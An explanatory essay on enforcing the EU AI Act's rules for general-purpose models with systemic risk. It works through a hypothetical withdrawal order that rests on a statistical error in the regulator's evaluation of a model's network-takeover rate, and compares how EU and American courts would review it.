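The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their most advanced capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale across the EU. The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that spells out these duties. Providers that haven't signed must show in some other way that they comply.

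The Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office, with advice from a scientific panel of independent experts.

| Step | Condition in the act | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Classification as a model with systemic risk | Training compute above the threshold, or a Commission decision | Argue that the model is an exception; request a reassessment six months after a designation |
| Alert from the scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | Wait to see whether the Commission acts |
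| Evaluation by the AI Office or experts it appoints | The provider's documents don't settle whether it complies, or the Office is investigating systemic risks | Give access to the model, which can include its source code, or risk a fine |
| Order to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" | Respond before the order; offer binding commitments instead; sue |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | "Necessary and appropriate" | The same |
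| Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intentional or negligent breach | Respond to preliminary findings; ask the court to cancel or reduce the fine |

The act requires a serious and substantiated concern before safeguards can be ordered, but it sets no explicit evidential threshold for the harsher step of taking a model off the market. A provider would argue that this step needs at least the same level of concern, and a court would probably agree, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

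The act lets the Commission "request" these measures and fine a provider that refuses, so the courts would very likely treat a request as binding and let the provider challenge it. They would probably not hear a lawsuit against an alert or an evaluation report alone, for much the same reason that the American appeals court refused to review the EPA's report on secondhand smoke.

Before the Commission orders a measure, it must tell the provider its exact grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. Anthropic had no such guarantee in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department's licence requirement for Fable 5 took effect immediately.

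The duties on providers have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, mainly to postpone separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but these would not have delayed the enforcement powers. The Commission does not appear to have used those powers to restrict any model so far, and no EU court has ruled on their use.

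### A restriction that depends on a miscalculation

Suppose the scientific panel warns that a new model can take over company networks. The AI Office builds 40 simulated networks and lets the model attack each one five times. The model takes over a network in 30 of the 200 attempts, or 15%. The Commission has announced it will restrict any model whose success rate is above 10% with 95% confidence. The Office calculates a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 21%, and the Commission orders the provider to withdraw the model from the EU.

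The Office has treated all 200 attempts as independent, but repeated attempts at the same network are correlated, much as the titanium dioxide particles clumped together. If the correlation is 0.5, the 200 attempts provide only about as much information as 67 independent ones (200/(1 + 4 × 0.5)). The interval then widens to about 8% to 25%, and its lower end falls below the Commission's limit.

The provider's best argument would be that the Office never considered this correlation. The evaluation was decisive, the correlation could have changed its result, and a judge can see why without choosing a statistical model. The code of practice would also help the provider, because it calls for companies' own evaluations to be scientifically rigorous and reproducible, and the Commission could hardly defend a lower standard for itself. The General Court would probably annul the order if it applied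 the reasoning in the titanium dioxide case.

The provider would go too far if it asked the judges to declare that the true interval is 8% to 25%. The interval depends on the correlation, which someone has to estimate from the data, and the Court of Justice criticised the General Court for settling this kind of question. A rival evaluation with a lower score would also achieve little by itself, because testing teams often get different numbers for the same model and EU judges do not choose between two plausible assessments.

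The Commission would answer that 30 verified takeovers are alarming whatever the interval. This is a good scientific point, and under *Pfizer* it might have justified a restriction, since the Commission would not have to prove that criminals were already using the model. But the Commission based its order on the 10% limit, and it can't replace its reasons once the case is in court. The Commission would have been safer if it had stated in the decision that the model had repeatedly taken over realistic networks, explained how that could lead to serious harm, and presented the success rate as a rough estimate.

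Other arguments would depend on how the Commission had acted. If it gave the provider no chance to respond, without an urgent reason, the court would probably annul the order on that ground alone, because the provider could have pointed out the correlation and that might have changed the outcome. If the Commission never considered a milder measure, such as checking customers' identities, the fipronil ruling would help the provider. After the titanium dioxide case, the complaint that the Commission ran only one evaluation would be weak.

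The provider might also argue that the ability came from the tools the testers supplied and wasn't a property of the model. The General Court accepted a similar argument about titanium dioxide. It held that the law allowed a cancer classification only for a substance with the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, and that the pigment caused tumours in rats only through the size and quantity of its particles. The Court of Justice did not rule on that part of the judgment. The argument looks weaker for AI, because the AI Act's criteria for designating models with systemic risk include the tools a model can access.

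An American court using arbitrary-and-capricious review would look for much the same mistake, and an agency that had not answered a comment about the correlation would probably lose. Relying on a single evaluation would be a bigger weakness in a court that followed the Fifth Circuit's decision on formaldehyde foam. But a provider that had not raised the correlation during the comment period might be unable to raise it in court, whereas EU courts generally let a company make an argument it did not make to the Commission. The remedy could also differ, because American judges sometimes send a flawed rule back to the agency but leave it in force meanwhile, while EU judges normally annul the measure, although they can keep its effects in place for a time. If the American restriction were an export control, like the one on Fable 5, a judge would probably not examine the calculation at all.

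In either system, the agency could prepare for this objection by repeating the calculation with several values for the correlation. EPA survived a similar objection to its ethylene oxide estimate because it could show that the disputed count would not have changed its choice of curve. If the AI Office found that the lower limit stayed above 10% only when the correlation was below about 0.1, it would know before the Commission acted that the order needed a different justification.

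Winning in court might not help the provider much. The General Court took more than two years to decide the titanium dioxide case and more than three to decide Pfizer's challenge to the virginiamycin ban, which the court's president refused to suspend in the meantime. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a Commission order, and the president rarely suspends one because of lost sales alone. The Commission could also correct its calculation after losing and adopt a new order. The provider would therefore do better to raise the correlation in its reply to the Commission, when the AI Office could still redo the calculation in an afternoon.
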